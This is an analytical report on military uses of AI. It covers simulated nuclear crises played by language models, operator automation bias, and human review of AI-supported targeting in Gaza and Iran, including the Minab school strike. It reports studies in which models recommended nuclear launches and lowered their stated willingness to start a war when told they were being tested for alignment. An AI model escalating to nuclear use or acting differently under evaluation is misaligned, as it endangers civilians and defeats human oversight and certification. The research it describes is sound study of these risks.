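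Jensen and colleagues decline to call that gap a bias. States have different nuclear doctrines, and good advice to Pakistan, which threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, may differ from good advice to the United States. Calling the difference a bias would require a neutral reference point, which the benchmark lacks. The gap still matters in practice if an army uses a model to predict what an enemy will do, since the model may predict nuclear threats from North Korea partly because of how its training texts describe that country.

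The language used can also affect whether a model recommends a nuclear strike. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country whose opponent could not retaliate. In one version the country was already winning, so a launch was unnecessary. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended launching in 40% of English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended it in 53% of English runs and 13% of Japanese ones, but in every French and Portuguese run. Five other models recommended launching in most runs in every language.

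Touchent then kept the prompt in English and changed only the language in which Claude Sonnet had to reason. The model launched in 93% of runs when it reasoned in English and in 37% when it reasoned in Japanese. An army that tests a model in English therefore cannot assume that an ally using it in another language will get the same advice.

### Simulated nuclear crises

Newer versions have since replaced the three models that Drinkall tested. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. On each turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

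Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 20 of the 21 games (95%). This figure may overstate actual use, because it includes every game in which a player chose "limited nuclear use" or anything above it on the ladder, and two of those higher steps are only threats. Payne said in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that the models cross the nuclear threshold "routinely". No model chose any of the eight concessions.

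All-out nuclear war occurred three times. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that, by Payne's own account, a model chose it only once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lower level of escalation, and a rule that simulates accidents raised it to the maximum.

Jensen and colleagues' results look very different from Payne's. Each model recommended using a nuclear weapon in less than 2% of its answers on escalation, although threats and use together ranged from 8% to 23% by model. Part of the difference arises because these percentages count individual answers, while Payne's count whole games. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, which gave the two players about 31 choices in total. If each choice independently had a 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, 47% of games would contain at least one.

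The rules of the game probably explain much of the rest. In Payne's simulation, the side that escalates further generally gains territory, and a side that gains enough wins outright, so conceding tends to lose the game. In one scenario, players receive a briefing that success "requires decisive nuclear action". A model that then uses nuclear weapons may be following its instructions more than showing a preference for such weapons. This obedience would still matter in a headquarters, where a commander's orders may be just as one-sided.

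Deadlines seemed to change behaviour sharply. GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in one of its six open-ended games and in all eight of its games with a deadline. But the deadline games also used different scenarios, including the one just quoted, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario. Still, the result shows that a model's restraint in one setting is weak evidence of restraint in another.

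### How much the set-up decides

The menu of actions offered to a model limits what a simulation can show. Half of the 30 options in Drinkall's simulation were strikes, which Drinkall acknowledges may have encouraged aggression. The menu also had no option to verify a target, warn civilians or ask for legal advice, so the simulation could not show whether a model would take these precautions. Jensen and colleagues checked their menu by adding "None of the above" to a sample of prompts. Models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation, often to combine listed options or attach conditions to them.

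Instructions have an even larger effect. Drinkall told the models to treat their decisions as if they affected real lives, but did not mention the law of war. Touchent told them that the leadership expected to win, and deliberately left out civilians and ethics. Touchent also presented the crisis as an academic game, because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. Those refusals are evidence of restraint, which the game format removes from the results. Even an apparently neutral instruction can matter. When Touchent told Claude Sonnet to do all its analysis in English, its launch rate in English rose from 40% to 93%.

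Models also respond differently when told they are being tested. Chupilkin repeated the experiment on starting a war, adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values". Average willingness to start a war fell from 20.7 to 7.3 out of 100, and all 20 models gave lower scores. Civilian victims became the most important factor for 12 models, up from three, mainly because the chance of success and domestic support lost influence. The relative weight on civilian victims did not clearly increase.

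Chupilkin's result is a problem for certifying models for military use. If the test is recognisable, the model may apply different priorities in the field. The result also complicates the idea of default values, because a model may have several sets, each tied to a type of prompt.

A language model can give different answers when asked the same question more than once. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, with the options in random order, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24% of prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A commander who asked only once would see one confident recommendation and no sign that another run might contradict it.

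The tested models also differ from those that armed forces would use. Drinkall chose models from companies with Pentagon contracts and argues that their tendencies could survive retraining, since developers find it hard to remove what a model has learned. This is plausible, but the simulations do not test it. Scale AI has built Defense Llama, a version of Meta's Llama 3 adapted for military planning. Training on the law of war might make such a model more careful about civilians, while training it to refuse fewer military requests might make it less careful. Jensen and colleagues therefore recommend testing the complete system, with its instructions, documents and tools.

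Finally, the models in Drinkall's and Payne's simulations act with no person to reject a bad choice. For systems that only advise an operator, a simulated strike on civilians is best read as a dangerous recommendation that the operator would have to notice and reject.

### What human players add

None of the studies by Drinkall, Payne, Touchent, Chupilkin or Jensen and colleagues includes a human comparison group, so it is hard to say whether the models' choices are unusual. Officers given Drinkall's menu might also bomb power stations 15 times per simulation, in which case the dual-use rate would reflect the game more than the models.

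*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared teams drawn from 107 national security experts with teams simulated by language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China over Taiwan. The models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts', and they changed significantly with the details of the scenario. The two groups also differed in how readily they chose to use autonomous weapons.

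The researchers had told the models to simulate a team of humans as accurately as possible, so the extra aggression was partly a failure of imitation. A model asked for its own advice might have answered differently. The study also used models from 2024, and the gap between models and humans may be larger or smaller with current ones.

Comparing a model with a human group can show where the model departs from the people it would advise, and whether its answers vary more from run to run than theirs do from person to person. The human answers would not be a standard of correctness. Experts can disagree sharply about the same crisis, so Jensen and colleagues think a fair baseline would need many of them, and players in a wargame know that nobody will die. For decision support, the most useful experiment would compare officers who receive a model's advice with officers who work without it.

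## How operators respond to machine advice

Operators can cause harm by accepting a machine's bad advice or by dismissing its good advice. Researchers have begun to measure both errors among soldiers, although many of the participants so far have been trainees and none of the experiments took place in combat.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, for example by approving a strike on a "command post" that drone footage shows to be a clinic. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. The software might miss a family sheltering next door, so nobody looks for them. Errors of omission are probably harder to notice afterwards, because there is no recorded recommendation to question.

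Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when the advice is correct. Researchers need to know how accurate the advice was before they can call an operator biased for accepting or rejecting it. It may be sensible to trust a system that is right 99 times in 100 and to ignore one that is right half the time.

Both errors have been linked to deaths. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, describe two accidents in 2003 involving the Patriot missile system. Its automated tracking and its equipment for telling friend from foe failed, and three people died. Patriot units also contributed by routinely relying on the automated settings.

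The opposite error, relying too little on a machine, may have occurred in 1988, when the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and acted on their own mistaken judgement. On that account, the crew would have spared the airliner if they had relied more on the system. The case is weaker evidence that operators generally distrust machines, because stress can also make people misread a display they trust.

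### Why a more accurate system can make people less watchful

Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when a machine was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. This is probably because checking takes effort and rarely uncovers an error when the machine is nearly always right. After confirming 300 correct recommendations in a row, an operator has good reason to expect the next one to be correct too.

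An invented example shows how human review can weaken as a system improves. Suppose one system makes 100 errors in 1,000 recommendations, and its wary operator catches 80, so 20 get through. A better system makes only 10 errors, but its operator has stopped looking closely and catches one, so nine get through. The better system still leads to fewer wrong strikes, but its operator now adds almost no protection. That matters if the system is moved to a place where it performs badly, as the early Maven models reportedly did. If it makes 100 errors per 1,000 recommendations there and the operator still catches only one in ten, 90 will get through.

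### The West Point experiment

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested how future officers respond to advice. They invited 529 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point to take a survey, and 236 completed it in return for a little course credit. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or younger who had attended university, drawn from Horowitz and Kahn's earlier survey of the public in nine countries.

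Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they identified ten more aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. Five of these ten rounds were harder because the picture completely hid one of the three features.

In most rounds, participants then received advice that they were told came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The adviser supposedly either had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested and trained. Participants could keep or change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right or wrong.

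The main analysis covers the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough to check the advice for themselves.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Easier trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed answer to follow wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Predicted rate of following advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

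By either measure, wrong advice misled cadets less than half as often as the public. The percentages differ because they have different denominators. The 3.9% and 9.0% appear to be shares of all the easier trials with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. The 8.3% and 18.2% come from a statistical model restricted to wrong advice. About half of the advice was wrong, so the model's rates should be roughly double the others. The cadets made 20 errors in about 258 trials with wrong advice, or 7.8%, which is close to the predicted 8.3%. The model's figures are more useful for judging human review because they estimate how often people accept the machine's advice when it is wrong.

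The figures for rejecting correct advice are less informative. The study counted participants as rejecting correct advice if they did not change their answer to match it, which seems to include people whose first answer already matched. If about 258 of the cadets' trials had correct advice, they "rejected" it nearly 90% of the time. But the cadets had been right in 77% of their practice rounds, so most of them probably had nothing to change. The counts do not establish Kahn and colleagues' conclusion that algorithm aversion was more common than automation bias in both groups. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's first answer.

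Cadets paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was said to be than to whether it was an AI. They changed their answers nearly twice as often for the well-tested adviser (8.5%) as for the one still in testing (4.6%), but about equally often for the AI (6.5%) and the human analyst (6.1%). Neither description made a significant difference in the public sample. The cadets' response is sensible in principle, since testing is a good reason to trust an adviser.

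The experiment has several limits. The cadets were student volunteers, not serving officers. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI tools were much more familiar, so the date may partly explain the gap between the groups. The experiment could not measure errors of omission, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice. The adviser was also wrong about half the time, so the experiment did not test the very accurate systems that seem most likely to make people careless.

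Identifying an aircraft is also a factual task with no moral stakes. The result does not show whether cadets would resist a machine's suggestion that four civilian deaths are acceptable, because that judgement has no established correct answer and nobody can check it by observation.

### Knowledge of AI and the effect of training

In their original study, Horowitz and Kahn gave the same aircraft task to 9,000 adults in countries including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. They scored each person's background in AI, combining knowledge, familiarity and experience, and measured how often people changed their answers after AI advice. With other factors held constant, people with the least background changed their answers 20% of the time. The rate rose to a peak of 25% as background increased, then fell to 16% among those with the most.

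Horowitz and Kahn explain the curve with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. On this account, complete beginners are wary of AI, people with some knowledge trust it too readily, and those with the most knowledge are better at judging when to question it.

The curve measures reliance, however, not bias, because it counts every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong. Horowitz and Kahn also looked at the changes that either corrected a mistake or made a right answer wrong, which bear more directly on good judgement. Among people who had done poorly during practice, the share of these changes that were corrections rose from about 50% for those with little AI background to nearly 70% for those with the most.

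Confidence also affected how people responded to AI advice. People who got every practice round right later changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right. This is partly reasonable, because someone who is usually right needs advice less.

Horowitz and Kahn compared different people at one time, so the curve may not show how individuals change as they learn. If it does, a short introductory course could make some operators rely on AI more without making them better at spotting its errors.

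The West Point results are encouraging about training but do not isolate its effect. The academy teaches all its cadets about AI, and they scored higher than the public sample on AI background. On balance, the cadets disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the public agreed. But AI background did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice when group membership was controlled for. The cadets' advantage might come from AI lessons, general military training, the kind of student West Point admits or the later survey date. A stronger test would randomly assign officers to training and compare how they handle right and wrong advice.

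Training operators would also achieve little if their orders contradicted it. Kahn and colleagues point out that standard procedures could require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. The organisation would then be more to blame for the resulting errors than the operator.

### Experiments on decisions to use force

Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross tested higher-stakes decisions in *Black Box Warfare* (2026). They built a replica of an AI system used in military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The researchers found no evidence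 of automation bias.

This is the most direct evidence so far against the assumption that soldiers approve a machine's targets without scrutiny, although Shereshevsky cautions that it is a single study with clear limitations. A preference for human advice also does not rule out over-reliance on machines, since a person could approve too many strikes from both sources while being a little stricter with the software.

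The formula for a confidence threshold given earlier, *W* / (*W* + *M*), can explain why the gap widens at high collateral damage without assuming any special fear of machines. Suppose that an officer gives a human report a 0.9 chance of being right and a machine's report 0.8. If a wrong strike is three times as bad as a missed target, the threshold is 0.75 and the officer would approve a strike based on either report. If there are more civilians nearby and a wrong strike is six times as bad, the threshold rises to about 0.86 and the officer would approve a strike based only on the human report. The officer's distrust of the machine has not changed, but it now affects the decision. Whether that distrust is a mistake depends on how reliable the two sources are.

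More detailed information removed the gap between the human and machine sources. According to the study's abstract, quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), such explanations also promoted more thoughtful evaluation of the software's recommendations. Greater acceptance is an improvement only if the recommendations are sound, so designers also need to know whether explanations help people reject the bad ones.

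Senior American officers' trust in AI also depends heavily on the harm the technology may cause. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. Each officer rated their trust in an AI-enabled technology in a series of hypothetical wartime scenarios, which varied the technology's precision, its autonomy and the number of civilians killed, among other things. On a scale from 0 to 1, the highest level of civilian deaths reduced trust by 0.31 compared with the lowest, the largest effect in the study. The highest precision raised trust by 0.11 compared with moderate precision, international regulation raised it by 0.09 compared with no regulation, and full autonomy lowered it by 0.09 compared with a mix of human and machine control.

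These answers suggest that officers do not trust AI unconditionally. But Lushenko measured what officers said about trust, not whether they followed advice. The scenarios also told them how many civilians had died, which an operator deciding on a strike can only estimate.

*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports an Australian experiment that comes closer to the decision an operator faces, although its 81 participants were trainee officers. They played a gunner protecting colleagues. In clips of about 20 seconds, a stranger produced either a weapon or a harmless object, and participants had to shoot or hold fire. Some clips carried labels like those from image-recognition software, and half of the labels were wrong.

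The labels had no significant effect, whether the footage was clear or blurred. In one comparison of the blurred clips, participants chose correctly slightly more often with wrong labels (72%) than with right ones (69%). But only 27 people saw the blurred clips, so the study could have missed a real effect.

The object the stranger held mattered far more. In the researchers' model of the clear clips, when a stranger in military clothing was wrongly labelled, participants decided correctly an estimated 94% of the time if he held a rifle but only 32% if he held an oddly shaped camera, meaning they would shoot the man with the camera about two times in three. Participants usually remained confident even when they were wrong.

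Many participants said they stopped trusting the labels after noticing the first mistake. This was reasonable because the labels were wrong half the time, but losing trust in a good system after one error would be algorithm aversion. Several participants also felt no urgency during the clips, whereas staff reviewing targets in a real campaign may have a long list and little time.

Participants tended to regard a label as helpful when it agreed with their own judgement, even if both were wrong. This is especially dangerous when the system is biased. In the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), the legal researcher Anna Rosalie Greipl gives the example of software that mistakes a disabled civilian for a threat because of how the person walks. An operator who makes the same assumption about what a threat looks like is likely to miss the error, even if they readily overrule the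 machine when they disagree with it.

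## Human review of AI-supported targets in Gaza and Iran

The Israeli and American armed forces both say that people decide which targets to attack, even when software helps to find them. Most of the evidence from the wars in Gaza and Iran about what those people check in practice comes from unnamed officers and officials. On several points, their accounts conflict with official statements or with each other.

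### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

Israel's two best-known targeting systems are Gospel, which recommends buildings and other structures as targets, and Lavender, which recommends people. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that intelligence staff used to produce about 50 targets in Gaza a year, and that Gospel produced 100 a day during the fighting of May 2021.

The main public account of Lavender is *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine, which drew on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said the software scored Gaza's residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Sharing a chat group with a known militant or changing phones often could raise the score. In the first weeks of the war, the system marked as many as 37,000 people.

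According to the officers, staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time. The army then let officers act on Lavender's output without examining why it had selected each person. Officers described spending about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the target was a man.

If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people had little or no connection to an armed group. Checking a target's sex would reveal few of those errors. It might catch the error if a militant had given his phone to his wife, but not if the software had mistaken a male police officer or aid worker for a fighter.

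The officers also said that in the early weeks the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant. On several occasions, they said, commanders approved strikes on senior militants that were likely to kill more than 100 civilians. Like a high non-combatant casualty value, a high limit means fewer strikes go to a superior for review.

The Israeli military rejected much of this account. It said it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and assess the military advantage and expected civilian harm of each strike.

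Both accounts could be partly true, since the military was describing its rules and the officers were describing what they did under pressure. The 20-second figure covers only the check on Lavender's recommendation, not all the human work before a strike. Finding the person, choosing a weapon and estimating who else was in the building were separate steps. The accounts of six officers are also not enough to establish how typical a 20-second check was.

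### The Maven Smart System and Claude in Iran

The United States and Israel began large-scale attacks on Iran on 28 February 2026. The main American targeting software was Palantir's Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven. According to the Arms Control Association, it combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. It also identified the unit best placed to strike a target and proposed a direction of attack and a munition. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, adds that Maven can suggest targets and help staff rank them. Staff plan a strike by clicking and dragging within a single program, which takes minutes instead of hours or days.

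O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that more than 1,000 targets were struck in the first 24 hours of the campaign, roughly one every minute and a half, and 13,000 within a month. After the first day, the average was a little over 400 a day.

In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credited Maven and a related data platform with cutting targeting timelines "from days into seconds". Stanley also told the House subcommittee that the time needed to synchronise targeting in the region had fallen from weeks to hours. The two figures evidently describe different parts of the process, and neither measures how long a person spends checking a target.

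Maven also reduces the number of people involved. CSET cites an earlier demonstration in which 20 people in a US Army corps used it to do work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. Much of the work it saved was probably routine, but some of those 2,000 people would have had a chance to notice a mistake.

Stanley stated that advanced AI is often more accurate than an analyst working alone. In older Pentagon data, however, human analysts were better at one important task, identifying objects. According to Air Force Times, figures published in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. The software has probably changed a good deal since then.

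Accounts differ on what Anthropic's Claude model did within Maven. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command, which ran the campaign, used Claude through Maven to generate targets. But The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" and instead works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Albergotti describes a smaller role for Claude, quickly scanning and summarising documents.

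The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The attackers struck about that many targets that day with Maven's help, so the figure may be the output of the whole targeting process rather than of Claude alone.

Some of the disagreement may be about wording. If Claude summarises forty documents and an analyst nominates a building based on the summary, one observer could say that Claude helped generate the target and another that it only processed text. Either way, a reviewer would need to know what the summary left out. Anthropic was publicly disputing military uses of its models with the Pentagon at the time. None of these accounts shows that Claude had any part in choosing the school that American missiles hit on the first day.

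### How much time each target gets

Simple arithmetic shows how the number of targets limits human review. Suppose that a headquarters must approve 500 targets a day, a little more than the average in Iran, and has 20 reviewers who each work one twelve-hour shift. Together they have

20 × 12 × 60 = 14,400 minutes,

which leaves about 29 minutes for each target. This assumes that one person reviews each target, and that reviewers take no breaks and do nothing else. The number of reviewers is invented, but the effect of changing the assumptions is clear:

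| Assumption | Minutes per review |
|---|---|
| 500 targets, one reviewer for each | 28.8 |
| A quarter of each shift goes on breaks, handovers and meetings | 21.6 |
| Two people review each target separately | 14.4 |
| 1,000 targets, as on the first day in Iran | 14.4 |
| All three changes together | 5.4 |

Half an hour may be enough time to review a radar station that appears clearly in that morning's imagery, but it is very little for an apartment building whose residents nobody has identified.

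The same calculation helps explain the 20-second reviews reported in Gaza. If these 20 reviewers had one day to clear 37,000 names, they would have about 23 seconds for each. At 29 minutes per name, the job would take them 74 days. An army that wants to use such a list almost immediately should therefore expect very short reviews.

A headquarters need not divide its time equally, however, so the average time per target can be misleading. If reviewers spent ten minutes on each of 475 straightforward targets, they would have more than six hours for each of the other 25. They would first need a good way to find those 25, such as looking for records that nobody had updated in years.

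Armies can also do much of the review in advance. Albergotti explains that Central Command keeps a list of fixed targets that the United States has compiled over decades, and that military lawyers scrutinise it. Reviewers normally look at a target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something looks odd, they are supposed to ask for computer vision software to compare satellite images more closely. So not all of the first day's 1,000 targets needed a first review that day, and many had probably been on file for years. In Minab, a town in southern Iran, the problem was that the file was old.

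### The strike on the school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school was in a building that had once been part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026) reports that between 2013 and 2016 the building was fenced off from the base, the watchtowers were removed and three public entrances were opened. The school had blue and pink walls and a sports field painted on the asphalt, and it had had an online presence for years. Publicly available satellite images showed that the building was in civilian use.

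The US Defense Intelligence Agency still had it coded as part of the base. Central Command officers reportedly used that code to create coordinates for the strike without checking it against current images or intelligence.

The record could have been corrected earlier. The Decoder, relaying a Los Angeles Times report, says that an intelligence analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, but the note never reached the people who needed it because the systems holding the information were not connected. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), relaying CNN's reporting, says that a separate surveillance tool also detected the changes, but its findings never reached the target database.

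Three sources told CNN that, for the sake of "expediency", senior officials ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. The Pentagon's software for developing targets had built-in alerts to prompt these checks. Analysts could not update all the records before the attacks began. The warnings concerned the age of the intelligence, and Just Security found no sign that anyone in the targeting chain knew the building was a working school.

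The missiles hit between about 10:00 and 10:45 a.m., when 170 to 264 pupils were present. Just Security describes three hits in rapid succession. After the first, the principal reportedly moved pupils into a prayer room and called parents to collect them. The second hit that room, and the third probably landed close by. It is unclear whether anyone in the American chain of command reassessed the target between the hits, or whether staff had programmed all three missiles in advance.

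Reported death tolls range from 156 to 182, and the reported number of children killed varies more, from 120 to 168. O'Connor gives 156 civilians, including 120 children. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) gives at least 157, also including 120 children. Just Security counts at least 165 pupils, teachers and parents. Iranian authorities reported at least 175 deaths, according to Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026), and Iranian state media later reported 168 children and 14 adults.

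President Trump at first blamed Iran, but the missiles were Tomahawks, which only the United States is known to have used in the war. A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit. By 11 March a preliminary inquiry had found that American forces were probably responsible. Michigan Public (2026) reported that a formal investigation would then interview everyone involved, from planners to those who carried out the strike.

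The investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April, according to Egypt Independent. An official said the later delay was because the failures went back years and might involve several layers of missteps. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the strike may have been a war crime (Yeung, 2026, *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime*). The Pentagon had not published its findings as of 26 November 2026.

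### Old data, human error and speed

No published evidence establishes that AI chose the school or caused the strike. Investigators considered the possibility, but officials told reporters that it was unlikely. Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blame the people who gathered the intelligence and maintained the target list. They also point out that the American military uses AI mostly to help find unknown or moving targets, whereas the base in Minab was fixed and planners had known about it for years.

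The same kind of mistake has happened without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because planners had relied on an outdated map. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make the error in Minab, since software can compare old and new satellite images and search public sources. Even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school. But according to CNN, a surveillance tool detected the changes, and the strike went ahead because nobody had transferred its findings to the database. Better detection would have helped only if the results had reached the officers who prepared the strike.

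The argument against the software is that its speed can let old errors get past the people who should catch them. Just Security suggests that if Maven or a similar tool took in old target codes without verifying them, it may have "laundered" the mistake by giving it a false appearance of analytical confidence. An entry from 2013 may look as reliable as one from last week when both appear on the same map with the same symbol. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often comes from false assumptions that nobody challenges. He said AI can speed up that kind of error if it merely copies existing military tasks.

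The reported alerts complicate the laundering argument. If the targeting software warned users that records were old, it did not hide their age, and officials decided to proceed anyway. The same report supports a different criticism, about speed, because officials apparently ignored the warnings for the sake of "expediency". It is unclear how much of that haste came from Maven. Commanders who wanted a massive opening attack might have skipped the checks with slower tools too, but they could not have prepared and struck so many targets at once.

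Attacking more targets tends to cause more mistaken strikes, even if the software adds no errors of its own. Suppose that one target record in 1,000 wrongly describes a civilian building as military, and that reviewers catch half of these errors. A campaign of 1,300 strikes would hit about 0.65 wrongly listed buildings on average. A campaign of 13,000 strikes, with equally reliable records and reviewers, would hit about 6.5. To keep the number of mistaken strikes constant, a force that attacks ten times as many targets must cut its error rate by 90%.

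Adding reviewers or giving each one more time will not necessarily expose an error. If three reviewers each miss one bad record in ten, but use different sources and make unrelated mistakes, one bad record in 1,000 will get past all three. If they all consult the same outdated entry, the second and third may add nothing. Just Security makes this point about military lawyers, whose review would not have exposed the error in Minab if it relied on the Defense Intelligence Agency's classification. A reviewer could have reread that classification for 29 minutes and still approved the strike, whereas a few minutes with recent images or a search engine might have stopped it.

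The evidence so far suggests that human decisions and old data were the direct causes. Speed and volume plausibly contributed, and the bypassed warnings are the strongest sign that haste mattered. The Pentagon's findings could change this assessment, particularly if they show which software displayed the target and what its users saw.

### Whether human approval amounts to control

In March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, wrote that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Nothing known about the Minab strike contradicts this. Critics have begun to question the value of his assurance because people prepared and approved that strike.

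In March, Human Rights Watch called for Congress to examine how American forces distinguish civilians from fighters and what part AI plays. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a hearing in Washington on 16 September said human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. This was probably the hearing that the House of Representatives' Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission listed as *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. The commission entered Abraham's article on Lavender into the record.

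Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, one of the commission's witnesses, later told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review the intelligence behind each target, which makes it harder to ensure meaningful human control and will lead to mistakes. He added that because software now does so much of the work of turning intelligence into recommendations, a flaw in its design can have outsized effects.

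The officers said the people who reviewed Lavender's names lacked the knowledge and time that such control requires, because they did not know why the software had chosen a person and spent too little time to find out. In Minab, the reviewers mainly lacked knowledge. Someone in the chain had the authority to remove the school from the list, and military experts told Albergotti that this would have happened if anyone had identified the school. Lack of time may have mattered less for that building, which had been misclassified for about a decade, than for the whole set of old records that analysts were trying to update before the war began.

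More time would help most if reviewers had to use it to consult a second source. For example, a targeting program could block any target whose record is more than a year old until someone has compared the record with a recent image. The alerts that CNN described apparently allowed officials to proceed without such a check. A mandatory check would have delayed some lawful strikes, and commanders might have demanded a way around it. Lewis told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, and so they do not get them.

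## Whether a machine should make moral judgements in war

Some writers think machines should eventually make some of the decisions to attack that armed forces now reserve for people, while others think this would be wrong even if machines made fewer mistakes than soldiers. Most of the debate is about autonomous weapons, but several of the arguments also apply to software that only advises.

### Arkin's case for delegation

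The best-known defence of delegating lethal decisions comes from the roboticist Ronald Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Soldiers often break the law of war, partly out of fear, anger or the need to protect themselves.
2. Machines need not have emotions or protect themselves, and they may have better sensors than people.
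3. Machines could therefore come to obey the law of war better than soldiers do.
4. If they did, using them would save civilian lives.
5. Armed forces should therefore develop such machines and, if they succeed, may have a duty to use them.

Arkin supports the first premise with a 2006 US Army survey of soldiers and marines deployed to Iraq. About 10% said they had mistreated civilians, and very angry soldiers were nearly twice as likely to have done so as those with little anger. About 17% agreed with treating all civilians as insurgents. Asked about reporting a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent civilian, 45% of the soldiers and 60% of the marines did not say they would do so.

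Howard's *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* defends Arkin's comparison by arguing that a machine need only do better than the average soldier. That is a reasonable standard, but the survey does not show how high it is. "Mistreatment" meant unnecessarily hitting or kicking civilians or damaging their property. The survey gives no figure for how often troops killed civilians unlawfully or by mistake, which is the rate a machine would have to beat.

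Several of the advantages in the second premise do not require a machine to make the decision. A remotely controlled robot has no life to protect either, and better sensors could help a human operator too. Arkin also suggests that robots could watch for abuses and report them, which an unarmed robot could do. Autonomy itself mainly adds speed, along with freedom from anger and from "scenario fulfilment", the tendency under stress to notice only information that fits one's expectations. Arkin cites the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner, as a probable case of scenario fulfilment.

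A machine that feels no hatred will still carry out an order motivated by it. Arkin's own list of the causes of war crimes includes unclear orders, pressure for a high body count and a poorly defined enemy, and replacing soldiers with machines would remove none of these. Soldiers can at least refuse an unlawful order, but armed forces may not want to give robots that ability.

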